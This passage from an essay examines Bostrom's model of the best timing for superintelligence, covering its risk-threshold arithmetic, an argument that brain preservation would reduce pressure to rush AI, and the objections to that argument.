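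Total views are the main exception. On these views, the important difference is between a future in which people flourish again and one in which they never do, wherever those people come from.

### Bostrom's 97 per cent

Reasoning about long lives and small chances also appears in the debate over how fast to develop AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what arrival date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would most benefit people now alive. The paper takes a person-affecting view that leaves out future generations. Bostrom compares humanity, which loses about 170,000 people every day, to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation.

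The simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly a life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom supposes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone with that risk every year can expect to live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

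(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life medicine would add. If it added only 20, launching would raise life expectancy only when the risk was below 33 per cent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97 per cent risk. The paper's later models let safety research reduce the danger over time and give less weight to distant years. Many of them favour reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered.

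Critics object that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Ordinary people care about their children and about the world not ending, and a count of their own remaining years omits both. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Letting the dying wait

In an August 2026 essay, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a co-author of the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors, gave a different reply. He argued that if society could preserve people who are about to die, they would not need AI to cure them within their natural lifetimes, so there would be less pressure to build AI before it was safe. The Cryonics Society calls the essay speculative commentary rather than a research result. According to *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, an online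 discussion, Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument that signing up for cryonics is better than hurrying towards a technological paradise.

Bostrom's simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone who dies without superintelligence goes into storage and has a chance *r* of revival into the same 1,400-year life. Not launching is then worth 40 + 1,400*r* years, and the highest risk worth taking falls by *r*:

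| Chance of revival | Life expectancy without launching | Risk below which launching raises it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 97% |
| 4% | 96 years | 93% |
| 10% | 180 years | 87% |
| 40% | 600 years | 57% |

The last row would be a large change, but it depends on a 40 per cent chance of actual revival. The neuroscientists' 40 per cent estimate covered only whether the brain keeps its information. The table also assumes that someone can develop a method of revival without superintelligence.

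If revival requires superintelligence, never launching it would mean that no one is revived, so the useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and ten years of safety research would reduce that to 10 per cent. Launching now gives people an 80 per cent chance of reaching the long life. In Bostrom's model, one in 40 people dies each year, so about 22 per cent would die during the wait. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.9 × 0.78, or 70 per cent, so launching now gives people better odds.

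With preservation, the chance becomes 0.9 × (0.78 + 0.22*r*), where *r* is the chance of revival. Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that anyone who expects superintelligence to reverse ageing should also expect it to be able to revive a well-preserved brain. That is a fair point about the method, but no technology can recover information the brain has lost. If the method is certain to exist, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the information survived, a 90 per cent chance that the store lasts ten years and a 90 per cent chance that the custodian uses the method, then *r* is 32 per cent. Waiting then gives a 77 per cent chance of reaching the long life. This closes about two thirds of the gap, and *r* would have to be around 50 per cent to close all of it.

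The result depends even more on how many people would die during the delay. The model assumes 22 per cent of the population would die in ten years, but at today's death rate only about 8 per cent would, because most people are not yet old. Waiting would then give 0.9 × 0.92, or 83 per cent, which would be better than launching now even if no one were in storage. Preservation therefore makes little difference to whether a short delay is in an average person's interest.

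Preservation makes more difference to the old and the ill, who Bostrom says should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal. A woman with one chance in three of surviving the ten-year delay would have an 80 per cent chance of the long life if the launch happened now. Waiting would reduce that to 30 per cent without preservation and 49 per cent with it, so even with preservation she has a strong interest in an early launch.

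Bostrom considered what would happen if deaths before launch almost stopped, though he did not analyse preservation. With future years discounted at 3 per cent annually, the best pause became longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains come early. At 1.5 per cent it grew more, especially where the risk from AI was high. Preservation should lengthen the pause less, since people who died would have only a chance of being revived.

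Discounting also reduces the value of the revival itself. At 3 per cent a year, a life that resumes in a century counts for about 5 per cent of the same life now. Nagel points out that the person in storage would not experience the wait, so someone could object that the person has no reason to discount it. Bostrom discusses, but rejects, a "full cup" view that extra years are worth little to anyone much past seventy. That view would support a longer delay, but it would also make reviving most of the people who die during the delay much less valuable.

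### Objections to the reply

Few people want preservation. Participants in *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* put the number who have signed up at a few thousand, while about 62 million people die each year. If a tenth of the dying were preserved with a 32 per cent chance of revival, the expected loss of life from a delay would fall by about 3 per cent. Zeleznikow-Johnston hopes that better evidence and more money would make the procedure cheap and widely available, but this could take longer than the delay that preservation is meant to support. Preservation also would not spare anyone the pain and decline that come before death.

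If a later AI launch killed everyone, people in storage would probably lose their chance of revival too. One participant in the discussion adds that an early and successful AI would help them, because storage would not have to last as long.

The argument also assumes that the wish to save the dying helps drive AI development. Zeleznikow-Johnston concedes that money and power are more plausible motives for the heads of AI companies, but thinks saving lives gives them a persuasive reason to offer the public. Taking away that reason might weaken their public case without slowing them down. Promoting cryonics could even speed them up, since the belief that every death is an emergency is also a reason to hurry.

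People who give great weight to future generations do not need the argument, because on the standard case for delay, deaths among people alive today are negligible compared with a reduction in existential risk. Preservation is more relevant to those who care mainly about people now alive but are not certain that speed would save them.

### If the AI keeps an archive

In Bostrom's simple model, a failed launch is the end for everyone. But the AI might keep an archive. By the same arithmetic, a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 more years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now. Anyone who thought the AI's victims had that chance of a good revival would have to accept the disturbing conclusion that launching raises life expectancy even if it is certain to kill everyone. The same reasoning implies that a custodian would benefit healthy people by freezing them against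 their will.

In one of Bostrom's later models, each additional year of life is worth slightly less than the one before. With the paper's middle setting and no discounting, the chance needed rises from about 3 per cent to about 7 per cent, which makes the conclusion harder to reach but does not rule it out.

The sum leaves out the possibility of a bad revival, which could cancel the gain. It also treats a life someone is living, among people she knows and with some control over it, as interchangeable with a small chance of a much longer life on a custodian's terms. Ruth had no such life left to give up when she chose preservation, but a healthy person has one, and so has good reason to refuse the exchange even if it offers more years on average.
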